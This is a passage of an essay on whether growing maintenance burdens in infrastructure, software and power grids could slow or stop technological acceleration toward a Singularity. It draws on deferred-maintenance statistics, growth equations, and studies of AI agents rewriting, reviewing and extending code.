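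Sometimes the money exists but managers can't spend it. Federal agencies pay rent to the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main landlord, and the rent goes into a fund for buildings. Congress limits how much GSA may spend from the fund each year. David Marroni of the Government Accountability Office testified in *Federal Real Property* (2026) that Congress had refused about $14.9 billion of the spending GSA requested between 2011 and 2025, mostly for construction and repairs. Congressional approval of a large project also takes 19 to 24 months on average. Of 17 major repair projects in GSA's 2024 request, 13 had appeared in earlier requests, and GSA estimates that they now cost $300 million more in total.

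In other cases, the people who save money by skipping maintenance don't suffer the consequences. The junior soldiers who sleep in neglected barracks don't write the defence budget. American highway funding created a similar problem from 1956, when the federal government began paying 90% of the cost of building interstate highways while the states had to maintain them. A state that let a road decay saved its own money and could hope for federal help once the road needed rebuilding. Congress began to correct this in 1976, when it let states spend federal interstate money on resurfacing.

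New construction also brings more prestige than upkeep. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton criticised his fellow historians for dating a technology by its invention and paying much less attention to the decades in which people use and repair it. Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel extended the argument in their essay "Hail the Maintainers" (2016) and their book *The Innovation Delusion* (2020). They think the worship of innovation lowers the status of people who keep things running and encourages leaders to build more than they can look after.

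But people can keep doing maintenance even if historians ignore it. In Canada, one of the few countries to have collected figures on repair, the economists Ellen McGrattan and James Schmitz found in 1999 that people had spent about 6% of national output on maintenance and repair between 1961 and 1993, several times what they spent on research. Even owners with large backlogs do most of the work. The American armed forces pay for about 80% of their maintenance needs, against an official goal of 90%, according to GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026). The unfunded work accumulates, and money alone won't clear it, because bases also struggle to hire maintenance workers. Private employers compete for them, and a recent federal hiring freeze made the shortage worse.

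### How large the backlogs are

The American government had $390.6 billion of deferred maintenance in September 2025, $21 billion more than a year earlier. The Treasury's figure comes from agencies' inspections of their own property and is unaudited. Most of the work is at the Defense Department, whose backlog grew from $137 billion in 2020 to $285 billion in 2025, as Task & Purpose reported. The 2025 backlog is about 11% of the estimated value of all the department's facilities.

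The cost of the maintenance backlog has grown faster than the physical damage. GAO found that the backlog for federal buildings rose from $171 billion in 2017 to $370 billion in 2024. But by 2022, inflation had cut the buying power of maintenance budgets by about 26%, so the work outstanding in 2017 would have cost about $231 billion in 2022.

Changes in how agencies count deferred maintenance can matter even more. GSA reported none in 2011 and $1.5 billion in 2012, after the accounting board clarified that repairs counted too. The State Department's estimate rose from $96 million to $3 billion in a single year. GSA's figure rose from $3.1 billion in 2022 to about $26 billion in December 2025, though the damage to its buildings can't have grown eightfold in three years.

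The best-known American estimate, from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025), covers private as well as public infrastructure. It calculates that the country needs $9.1 trillion of investment between 2024 and 2033 and will probably get $5.4 trillion, which leaves a gap of $3.7 trillion. This gap isn't a maintenance backlog, and the society's grades also measure more than upkeep. They give equal weight to eight criteria, including capacity, future need and innovation, so a sound bridge that is too narrow for its traffic can lower the grade. The country's overall grade was a C, the highest since the reports began in 1998. ASCE credits part of the improvement to a large infrastructure law that Congress passed in 2021, so government spending can evidently reverse neglect.

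Britain has a similar problem. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, added up departments' estimates and found a maintenance backlog of at least £49 billion for public buildings. Hospitals, schools and military property each accounted for more than £10 billion. According to the office's earlier reports, education officials calculated in 2020 that England's schools needed £5.3 billion a year, but the Treasury provided an average of £3.1 billion. Health officials also moved £4.3 billion from the budget for buildings and equipment to daily running costs between 2014 and 2019. Hospitals could use that money to treat more patients immediately, but their roofs and boilers continued to age.

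Many of the organisations that publish these figures would benefit if someone acted on them. Civil engineers would design much of the work that ASCE wants Congress to fund. The Public Buildings Reform Board, which recommends federal buildings for sale, has a stronger case for selling them if repairs look unaffordable. According to CoStar, the board found that GSA has received about 0.375% of its buildings' replacement value each year for maintenance and repairs, compared with an industry norm of 2% to 4%. For a building with a replacement value of $100 million, that means $375,000 a year instead of at least $2 million. The shortfall is very large even if the norm is generous.

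Physical measurements depend less on what anybody hopes to spend. Federal records, for example, show that the share of American bridges in poor condition fell from about 7.5% to 6.8% between the society's 2021 and 2025 reports, which still leaves some 42,000 bridges in poor condition.

### How a bridge in Pittsburgh fell

The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh was in poor condition when it collapsed in 2022. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2024.

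The bridge carried a busy road over a wooded ravine. Its builders used weathering steel, which usually needs no paint because a tight layer of rust forms and protects the metal beneath. This works only if the steel can dry out between showers. Dirt had blocked the bridge's drains, so water and road salt ran down its legs, and wet debris collected around their bases. The protective layer failed, and the steel eventually rusted through.

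Inspectors saw this happening. In reports from 2005 to 2021, they repeatedly recommended maintenance and repairs, including work on the drainage. They rated the bridge as poor from 2011, but the city, which owned it, repeatedly failed to act.

The bridge's 26-ton weight limit, set in 2014, was based on calculations that contained serious errors. The engineers allowed for too little asphalt on the deck and overestimated the strength of the corroded legs. The investigators concluded that correct calculations would have required the city to close the bridge.

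Before dawn on 28 January 2022, a corroded plate on the southwest leg gave way. The bridge fell into the ravine with a bus and four cars on it, and another car drove off the broken edge. Several people were hurt, but nobody died. The board blamed the city for not carrying out the recommended work and said poor inspections and weak state oversight had contributed.

The replacement bridge cost about $25 million and opened within a year. The federal government paid for it, rather than the city that had skipped the maintenance. The city did examine its other bridges more closely, and it closed another large one for repairs in February 2023.

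### Progress alongside the backlog

Neglect on this scale hasn't stopped technical progress. The American federal maintenance backlog more than doubled between 2017 and 2024. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2024 American companies had built many of the most capable models.

NASA is a closer test because it needs its neglected buildings to do its work. In a budget request for 2023, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, NASA described crumbling facilities as a routine problem and warned that it couldn't maintain its pace of missions with its antiquated power and water systems. NASA was asking for money, so it had reason to stress the danger. Even so, it launched the Artemis I spacecraft on a flight around the Moon in November 2022.

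Managers can limit the harm by choosing carefully which maintenance to put off. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2008) describes visits to twelve sites at six agencies with large backlogs. Staff at a veterans' hospital repaired operating rooms before offices. At another site, a tarpaulin protected a multimillion-dollar machine from a leaking air-conditioning system. The agencies were still doing their work, though officials warned that a serious accident could interrupt it. Twelve visits can't represent the whole government, and temporary fixes like the tarpaulin may fail.

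Putting off maintenance does harm even where work continues. Emergency repairs can cost three to ten times as much as preventive maintenance. At an Indian Health Service medical facility, sinking foundations opened a gap at the emergency department entrance, where a patient fell and was injured. Research suffers too. Department of Energy officials told GAO that they lacked the money for necessary work on utilities at their science laboratories. Better upkeep might well have sped up progress. But the whole federal backlog equals only about 1.3% of a year's American output, so its size alone doesn't suggest that the economy can no longer afford new technology.

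### Lock-in and Kurzweil's reply

Old technology can also slow progress when it stays in use because too much else depends on it, a problem called lock-in. Engineers at the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, for instance, struggle to find parts for equipment that manufacturers no longer make, but they can't simply replace the dam.

Lanier thought software was especially vulnerable. In Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation*, he argued that the cost of reversing a mistake in digital infrastructure "rises over time to infinity". One of his examples was MIDI, a 1983 standard that lets electronic instruments and computers exchange music. Each new keyboard or program that uses MIDI makes it more expensive for everyone to switch to something better. He thought fixing such systems might take centuries. The music industry adopted a much improved version in 2020, but designed it to keep working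 with the old one.

Kurzweil had already replied to this argument in 2001. He asked why every part of the internet kept expanding if complicated supporting equipment caused lock-in. He thought instead that transport had stopped advancing because electronic communication was meeting many of the needs people used to travel for. In the 2005 chapter that Alan reprints, he claimed that information technology had changed rapidly "unimpeded by any lock-in phenomenon", despite huge investments in existing networks.

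His explanation for transport, a lack of demand, can't account for why airliners fly no faster. Airlines carried about 1.7 billion passengers in 2001 and well over 4 billion in 2024, even though video calls had become cheap and common.

The internet's history shows that Kurzweil was right that lock-in needn't stop growth, but wrong that information technology escapes it. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the original system allows about 4.3 billion of them. Engineers published a replacement with vastly more addresses in the 1990s. The central pool of old addresses ran out in 2011, but only about half of Google's users now connect through the new system. Despite this lock-in, the internet kept growing because engineers found a way for many devices to share one address.

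Government software is a harder case, because its owners can't easily work around it. In 2019 GAO identified the ten critical federal systems that most needed modernising. They were between 8 and 51 years old, and together cost about $337 million a year to run and maintain. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising only three. GAO then published a new list of 11 systems, eight of which used outdated programming languages. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems.

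The main American system for individual tax accounts dates from the 1960s. The IRS has tried for decades to replace it, but it holds the records of well over 100 million taxpayers, and programmers must keep changing it whenever Congress changes the tax rules. Most Americans now file electronically because programmers built newer services on top of the old system, but the core remains almost impossible to replace. This is expensive for the IRS, but it hardly affects a company training an AI model, which can buy new chips and write new programs without touching the tax system.

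### Electricity for AI

AI companies have to rely on the existing electricity grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The grid is in mediocre shape. The American Society of Civil Engineers lowered its grade for energy to D+ in 2025, one of only two categories to fall that year, according to SmartBrief's *The US just got its best infrastructure report card*.

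Much of the grid is old, but its lack of capacity is a bigger problem for AI companies. New power stations and transmission lines count as expansion, not maintenance, under FASAB's definition. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, held an auction in December 2025 to secure generating capacity for the year starting in June 2027. The auction fell about 6,600 megawatts short of its target, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Data centres accounted for most of the growth in expected demand.

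Expanding the power grid is slow. Power plants that opened in 2023 typically took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, according to the Berkeley laboratory. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive. This shortage also delays maintenance, because a utility replacing a worn-out transformer joins the same queue as one connecting a data centre.

Some companies avoid part of the wait by generating their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI started its Memphis data centre in 2024 with on-site gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time. But turbine manufacturers also have long waiting lists, and each private power station adds to the maintenance work.

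In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a retired reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that had the 1979 accident. The owner had closed the surviving reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. Restoring it will cost an estimated $1.6 billion, and the owner hopes to restart it in 2027.

A three-to-five-year wait is a serious problem for a company racing its rivals. It matters less to a 60-year-old who hopes to see the Singularity by 2048, unless each further expansion of AI requires another wait as long.

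## When upkeep slows growth and when it stops it

Upkeep slows progress even when people do it on time, because a programmer who is repairing an old system can't be building a new one. According to the engineering objection, this work grows as systems become larger and more numerous. It stops growth, however, only if its share of the total work keeps rising as systems grow. If a company has 100 programmers and 60 of them maintain its software, the other 40 can write new programs. If the company doubles in size and maintenance still takes 60% of the staff, 80 people will be writing new programs. If maintenance takes 80%, only 40 will, and at 100% nobody will.

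### How much work goes into upkeep

Statistics on software maintenance are easy to misread because programmers call almost any change to a finished program "maintenance". Adding a payment page to an online shop counts as maintenance, even though customers can now do something new, while replacing an old payroll program with one that does the same job counts as development. Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, therefore define upkeep as all the work that keeps an organisation's software doing what it already does, including fixing faults, adapting programs to new environments, improving their quality and building replacements.

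They compared surveys of Norwegian organisations over twenty years. The last column below adds together their figures for new features and entirely new systems.

| Year | Upkeep as a share of development and maintenance | New functions as a share of all IT work |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 44% | 39% |
| 1998 | 62% | 25% |
| 2003 | 61% | 25% |
| 2008 | 64% | 23% |
| 2013 | 65% | 21% |

Upkeep's share jumped between 1993 and 1998. Preparations for the year 2000, which many old programs couldn't handle, explain part of the jump, but the share barely changed from 1998 to 2013. The small rise after 2008 could easily be chance. Over the whole period, the average number of people using the organisations' main systems rose from 541 to more than 92,000, mostly because customers began to use them directly.

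The last column is more favourable to the engineering objection. By 2013, staff spent only about a fifth of their time making software do anything new, partly because running the computers and helping users took 43%. But nine in ten organisations were outsourcing some of their IT work by then, so outside firms may have been writing many of the new programs. The figures are also managers' estimates, and most of the organisations that answered were different each time.

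In 2013 the Norwegian staff spent 79% of their time on work other than new functions. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) gives a similar figure for American federal IT, with 80% of spending going to existing systems. Both figures include a great deal of routine operation, so repairs take less than four-fifths of the effort.

Physical equipment seems to need a smaller share. *Capital Maintenance and Depreciation over the Business Cycle* (Albonico, Kalyvitis and Pappa, 2013) reports that between 1956 and 1993 Canada spent about a third as much on repairs as on new buildings and equipment, so repairs made up about a quarter of the combined spending. For manufacturers' equipment, the share was 36%.

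### Does the share rise with size?

Upkeep seems to take a rising share of spending on American roads, railways, airports and water systems. Brookings' *Four recent trends in US public infrastructure spending* finds that operation and maintenance took 44.4% of public infrastructure spending in the 1970s and 56.7% in 2023.

However, upkeep's share also rises when people build less. Total infrastructure spending fell from a peak of 2.77% of national output in 1975 to 2.32% in 2023. Applying the shares to these totals suggests that operation and maintenance rose only from about 1.2% to 1.3% of output, while construction fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Most of the fall in total spending was in highways, where spending dropped because the country had finished building the interstate network. So upkeep's share grew mainly because a construction boom ended.

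The rise wasn't steady either. ENR, a construction-industry magazine, reported that the share was 54% in 2004 and had been fairly constant since the early 1980s. Brookings gives a lower average for the 2000s, 49.5%, so the way officials compile these figures can change them by several points.

DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* describes a survey of 487 American organisations, begun in 1977. On average, their programmers spent half their time on maintenance, and those in larger companies spent more. But 42% of this maintenance consisted of improvements that users had asked for, which leaves about 29% of working time for upkeep, not counting replacement systems. Programmers in larger companies may have spent more time on maintenance because they were repairing more faults, or because more users were asking for new features.

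Upkeep takes a large part of the effort. Its share has sometimes risen, but none of these records shows it climbing steadily towards 100%. Twenty or fifty years may be too short to see such a trend, so it also helps to work out what would cause one.

### A growth equation fitted to cities

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, proposed an equation that includes both growth and upkeep. The team, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, first measured how various quantities depend on a city's population. They fitted each quantity Y to the formula

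Y = Y₀N^β

where N is the population, Y₀ a constant and β (beta) shows how quickly Y rises with size. If β is 1, a city with twice as many people has twice as much of the thing measured.

| Quantity | β | When the population doubles, it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 2.4 times as large |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 2.2 times as large |
| Housing, United States | 1.00 | 2.0 times as large |
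| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 times as large |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 1.7 times as large |

Big cities need less road per person because more people share each street. They also have more patents and higher wages per person, which Bettencourt and his colleagues attribute to people exchanging ideas.

Next, they assumed that a city uses its resources either to support the people it has or to add new ones. If supporting one person costs R a year and adding one costs E, then Y = RN + E(dN/dt), where dN/dt is the rate at which the population grows. Rearranging this gives

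dN/dt = aN^β − bN

Here a is Y₀/E and b, the upkeep per unit, is R/E. The same form can describe a stock of machines or programs.

The share of resources that goes into upkeep is bN divided by aN^β, or (b/a)N^(1−β). If β is below 1, this share rises with size until it reaches 100% and growth stops. If β is exactly 1, the share stays constant. If β is above 1, the share falls, so a system that can cover its upkeep at the start can do so more easily as it grows.

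### What upkeep does to the date

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The starting size is 1 and a is 0.1 per year, so without upkeep the system would initially grow by 10% per year.

| β | Upkeep b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | Growth levels off at a size of 16 |
| 1 | 0.05 | Growth continues at 5% a year |
| 1.25 | 0 | The formula reaches infinity after 40 years |
| 1.25 | 0.05 | Infinity after 55 years |
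| 1.25 | 0.09 | Infinity after 102 years |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | The size stays at 1 forever |

In the first case, upkeep stops growth. The system takes a century to reach 8.6, by which time its growth has slowed from 5% a year to less than 1%. Without upkeep, it would pass 16 after 40 years and continue growing.

The cases with β at 1.25 are forms of hyperbolic growth, and upkeep mainly delays the explosion rather than preventing it, though the delay can put it beyond a lifetime. A 60-year-old today has some chance of being alive in 40 years, very little in 55, and practically none in 102. A child born this year will probably be alive in 55 years but probably not in 102.

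Upkeep affects those dates most when it takes nearly everything. Raising b from zero to 0.05 delays infinity by 15 years, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 delays it by another 47. By the same formula, cutting b from 0.09 to 0.08 would bring the date forward by 22 years.

The 102-year case would also look ordinary at first. For the first 25 years the system grows by between 1% and 2% a year, about as fast as a rich country's economy. But it reaches about 15 times its original size by year 75 and about 95,000 times by year 100. Slow growth today is therefore evidence against an explosion soon, but only weak evidence against one much later.

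If b rises above 0.1, the outcome depends on the starting size. At 0.11, a system that starts at size 1 shrinks because upkeep removes more than growth adds, while one that starts at size 1.5 grows slowly at first and eventually explodes.

### Why innovations would have to come faster

Bettencourt and colleagues argue that when β is above 1, a growing city runs short of resources before it becomes infinitely large. If nothing else changes, it then stagnates and collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the values in the equation, as piped water or railways might, and a new period of growth begins.

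Each new period starts from a larger population. The time until the formula gives an infinite population is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the period, so each period is shorter than the last and the next innovation has to arrive sooner. With β at 1.25, a city that starts a period 16 times as large has half as much time to innovate.

They tested the idea on the history of New York and found several bursts of accelerating growth, each shorter than the one before and separated by slower periods. The best-fitting value of β was 1.09. At that value, the pressure to innovate increases very gradually. New York would have to become about 2,200 times as large for its growth periods to be half as long.

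The wider evidence is weaker. The team cites Kurzweil's 2005 book as support for ever shorter waves of technological change, so the two don't independently confirm each other. The team also cites world population, which had stopped following a hyperbolic curve well before 2007. The exponents come mostly from comparing different cities in a single year. Large cities may have more patents per person partly because inventors move there from smaller ones. If so, a country whose cities all grew together would gain less than the formula predicts.

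A civilisation might also choose to stop growing. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* applies this reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. Perhaps some collapse when innovation falls behind, while others notice the danger and choose stability over growth.

### When skipping upkeep pays

Postponing upkeep frees money to invest, so it may speed growth for a while. In the earlier steady case, where β is 1, a is 0.1 and b is 0.05, a system that does all its upkeep grows from 1 to 1.65 in ten years. One that skips all upkeep and invests the savings grows to 2.72.

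The second system has skipped 0.86 units of upkeep in total and is 1.07 units larger. It stays ahead only if the eventual repairs take less than 1.07 units, or about 1.24 times the upkeep it skipped. This is again an illustration, and it favors the second system because it assumes that nothing works any worse until the repairs are due.

Most postponed jobs don't become emergencies. If those jobs cost the same as they would have on time, deferral is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one job in eight ends in an emergency repair at three times the price, the low end of the federal range. If every postponed job became such an emergency, the repairs would cost 2.58 and the system would end up with only 0.14, far less than it started with.

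Companies shift spending between maintenance and new investment. Mejia (2024), in *Tax Policy and Maintenance Behavior*, found that large American freight railroads respond strongly to the relative cost of maintenance. When taxes on capital fall, they move money from maintenance to new investment.

But the savings don't always go into growth. Albonico and her colleagues found that Canadian manufacturers spent more on maintenance in good years and less in bad ones. Some of these cuts were sensible, because machines that stand idle in a recession need less maintenance. Others probably just saved cash when sales were falling. A company that skips repairs for that reason has to pay for them later, without the extra growth that might have covered the expense.

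### Solow and the source of growth

The economist Robert Solow published the standard model of economic growth in 1956. Its central equation has the same form as the one for cities. People invest part of what they produce, and part of their capital (machines and buildings) wears out each year. Capital has diminishing returns, so β is below 1, and in practice it is often about a third. Eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out, and capital stops growing.

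Economies have nonetheless continued to grow, which Solow attributed to technical progress, because it lets the same machines and workers produce more. In his model, faster wear lowers the level of output but doesn't permanently reduce its growth rate. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, the population is constant and the rate of wear rises from 5% to 7.5%. With β at a third, output eventually settles about 14% below its original path. It then grows at 2% a year again, but reaches each level seven to eight years later than it would have.

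This result helps the case for a Singularity, but it depends on taking technical progress as given. If engineers have to leave research to look after old systems, the 2% itself will fall, which the model cannot show. The model also leaves out decisions about repair. McGrattan and Schmitz (1999), in *Maintenance and Repair*, complain that people in such models make hardly any further choices about a machine once they have bought it.

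Later economists tried to explain growth from within their models, at first by finding reasons why β might equal exactly 1. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, called this assumption "very nonrobust", because a small change in it produces a completely different outcome. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.05, growth levels off at 1,024 times the original size if β is 0.9, but reaches infinity after 139 years if β is 1.1. Solow thought it more promising to explain how innovation happens. Whether β is exactly 1 matters less for a forecast about one lifetime, since a system with β very close to 1 would look much like steady growth for a century or more.

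### Tainter on the costs of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made a gloomier argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, raise armies and dig canals, all of which need continuing support. The early solutions bring large benefits, but later ones tend to take more resources and achieve less. A society that already spends most of its surplus on upkeep has little left for the next invasion or bad harvest.

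His best-known example is the Roman Empire. Conquest paid well at first because the Romans seized treasure that their neighbours had built up over centuries. Afterwards they had to pay for governors and frontier armies mainly from each year's harvest. Emperors who ran short of money put less and less silver in the coins.

Bettencourt and colleagues assume that upkeep per person stays the same as a city grows, whereas Tainter thinks it increases. If total upkeep were bN^1.5 instead of bN, then even with β at 1.25 and b at 0.05, size would level off at 16. The bold version of the engineering objection depends on a similar assumption, that upkeep rises faster with size than output does.

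Modern invention shows some of the falling returns that Tainter describes. Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter calculated in 2010 that American patents per inventor had fallen by more than a fifth since the mid-1970s. Lobo had also worked on the study of cities, which showed that larger cities produced more patents per person. The two results are compatible, because big cities can be better places to invent while invention becomes harder everywhere.

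Decline isn't inevitable even on Tainter's account. He accepted that a new source of energy or an important invention can postpone the problem, much as innovations restart growth in the city model. Societies can also simplify. He later described how the eastern half of the Roman Empire, which lasted until 1453, survived the loss of much of its territory in the seventh century by cutting the cost of its army and government.

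### Does an equation about cities apply to AI?

AI software is easier to expand than a city, because copying a trained model takes minutes, while a person takes about 20 years to become productive by Bettencourt and colleagues' rough estimate. They interpret E/R, the resources needed to add a person divided by those needed to support one for a year, as this 20-year period. Its inverse, 1/20, matches the value of 0.05 used for b in the examples.

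In the equation, making copies with fewer resources speeds up growth but doesn't change where it ends. Since a is Y₀/E and b is R/E, cutting E to a tenth makes both ten times as large. With β at 1.25, the 55-year wait shrinks to five and a half years. With β at 0.75, growth reaches its ceiling ten times as fast, but the ceiling is still 16 because it depends on how much each copy produces compared with what it needs to keep running.

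Upkeep may also grow more slowly than the number of copies. Treating a sick teacher doesn't cure any other teacher, but programmers who fix a fault in an AI model can send the correction to every copy. In the extreme case, upkeep is a fixed amount B however many copies there are, and the equation becomes dN/dt = aN^β − B. If β is 0.75 and B is 0.05, growth no longer levels off. At a size of 16, upkeep takes only about 6% of aN^β, where before it took all of it.

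This is a strong objection to using the city equation for software alone, but a much weaker one for the machines that run the software. Each working copy needs chips and electricity, and sending a correction to a million copies doesn't replace burnt-out chips. To run twice as many copies at once, AI companies need roughly twice as much hardware of the same kind, and they will have roughly twice as many hardware failures.

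Nobody has measured β for a population of AI researchers either, and the city data can't supply it. A city gains from bringing together people with different knowledge. A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they may produce far fewer than a thousand times as many useful ideas as one copy, although they can divide up a task and exchange results very quickly. As with r, the return to research effort, a value of β slightly above or below 1 can decide whether growth explodes or fades.

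## Whether machines can take over the upkeep

The engineering objection also assumes that machines will not take over the upkeep soon. If they did, upkeep would still take work, but it would no longer keep people from building new things. A company with 60 of its 100 programmers on maintenance could move all 60 to new programs, raising the number of people writing them from 40 to 100.

Maintenance combines several tasks, and machines are much better at some than at others. When a hospital lift stops between floors, somebody first has to find out why. If the control program is at fault, a programmer corrects it, but if a cable has frayed, a mechanic replaces it. Either way, a manager has to decide that the repair is worth the money.

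### Finding the fault

At the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011, the computer scientist James McLurkin could not get his small swarm of robots to work, so Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had to give his talk early, as he recalls in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*. A wireless microphone or the room's network was apparently interfering with the robots' communications, and nobody could work out how to fix it. The incident illustrates why diagnosis is hard, though one failed demonstration is no evidence about the Singularity. Each robot may have been in perfect order, but the trouble came from a combination of robots, microphones and room that McLurkin had probably never encountered in his laboratory.

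AI can already diagnose some faults in computer systems. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes ITBench-AA, a test in which a model scores nothing for an incident if it misses any root cause. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 46.7%, and GPT-5.5 was close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher. In one incident, the correct diagnosis was human error, because people had taken servers offline for maintenance.

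### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most impressive example of AI maintaining software comes from a company that sells AI. Bun is a set of tools for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory when the program no longer needs it. A program may slowly fill the computer's memory if they forget, or crash if they release the same piece twice. Rust, another language, prevents most such mistakes before the program can run.

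*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days. He spent about three hours with the model working out rules for the translation and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of the model translated a file, and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. At peak, about 64 copies worked at once. Early on they kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner changed their instructions. The copies then corrected the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

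The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Replacing an old program with one that does the same job counts as upkeep under Veld and Krogstie's definition, so the Bun rewrite was a very large maintenance job. The rewrite also weakens the argument about lock-in. Sumner writes that until very recently, a project like Bun could not reverse its choice of language. Lanier expected the cost of reversing such choices to rise towards infinity, but this reversal cost $165,000 and took a few weeks of an engineer's attention.

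Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the project favourably. Outsiders have confirmed parts of his account. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the company relies on the new version. In a test by Prisma, a database company, the old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new version's stayed below about 120 megabytes for all 4,096.

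The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, the model left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. Sumner's notes for a later release, *Bun v1.4.1*, list fixes for 202 further issues. That total is hard to interpret because Bun's developers were already fixing long lists of faults before the rewrite.

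Bun was an unusually suitable candidate because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and people had spent years writing tests that worked on either version. But a programmer replacing a tax system from the 1960s may have no complete set of tests and no colleague who remembers why a particular rule exists.

### More code than people can check

Results from ordinary companies are less dramatic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for general trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

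Developers completed about 12% more changes when they first adopted AI. The gain grew as they used it more, and output approached double only in the tenth month. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects don't lead to reversals, and developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain.

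Adopting AI raised output less in older code repositories, where upkeep matters most. Output rose by 44% in repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

The share of changes that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend in the public code of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers, where human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines.

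This shortage of human attention limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, comparing each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With the latest tools, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more versions. The study also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in the new apps' total use.

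They estimate that AI's output and human work at the next stage are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple version of their model is

Q = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Q is finished output, A is what AI produces and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. All three start at 1, and the equal weights are only an illustration. Doubling A raises Q by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by just 26%, because H has not changed. If machines could also do the checking, this limit would disappear.

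All this also adds to the upkeep. Lines of code rose about seventeenfold in the same data, although programmers discard many of them.

### Does AI-written code last?

If AI wrote code that soon needed fixing, it would create much of the work it was supposed to remove. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tested this on 648,959 lines added to 215 open-source projects and found that code from AI agents was no more likely than human code to need early changes. When each batch of changes counted equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given time.

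Other researchers have reached different answers, partly because they measure differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison in 88 ways. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every version showed either no difference or longer survival. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. The comparison of Devin's code with human code in the same projects could detect only differences of about threefold or more. People still made most of the later changes to agents' code.

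Survival is also an imperfect measure of code quality. Some old code survives because it works well, and some because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

A laboratory test gives a more worrying result. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent had to extend its own earlier code without any record of its previous reasoning. For example, an agent first built a program to search Python code, then had to add support for JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that had built the program around Python alone had to rewrite much of it later.

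No agent got through every stage of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the stages. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* now lists the much newer GPT-6 Astra only slightly higher, at 16.3%.

The researchers also measured how far complexity had built up in a few overgrown functions, the blocks that make up a program. They gave each function a weight equal to its complexity (the number of separate routes through it) times the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with a complexity of 16, which has a weight of 160, and ten nine-line functions with a complexity of 2 each, which have a combined weight of 60. Its erosion is then 160/220, or 73%, which is typical of the agents' code.

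Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. This looks a lot like technical debt. Human projects also eroded, but less often and to a lesser degree. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the later decline.

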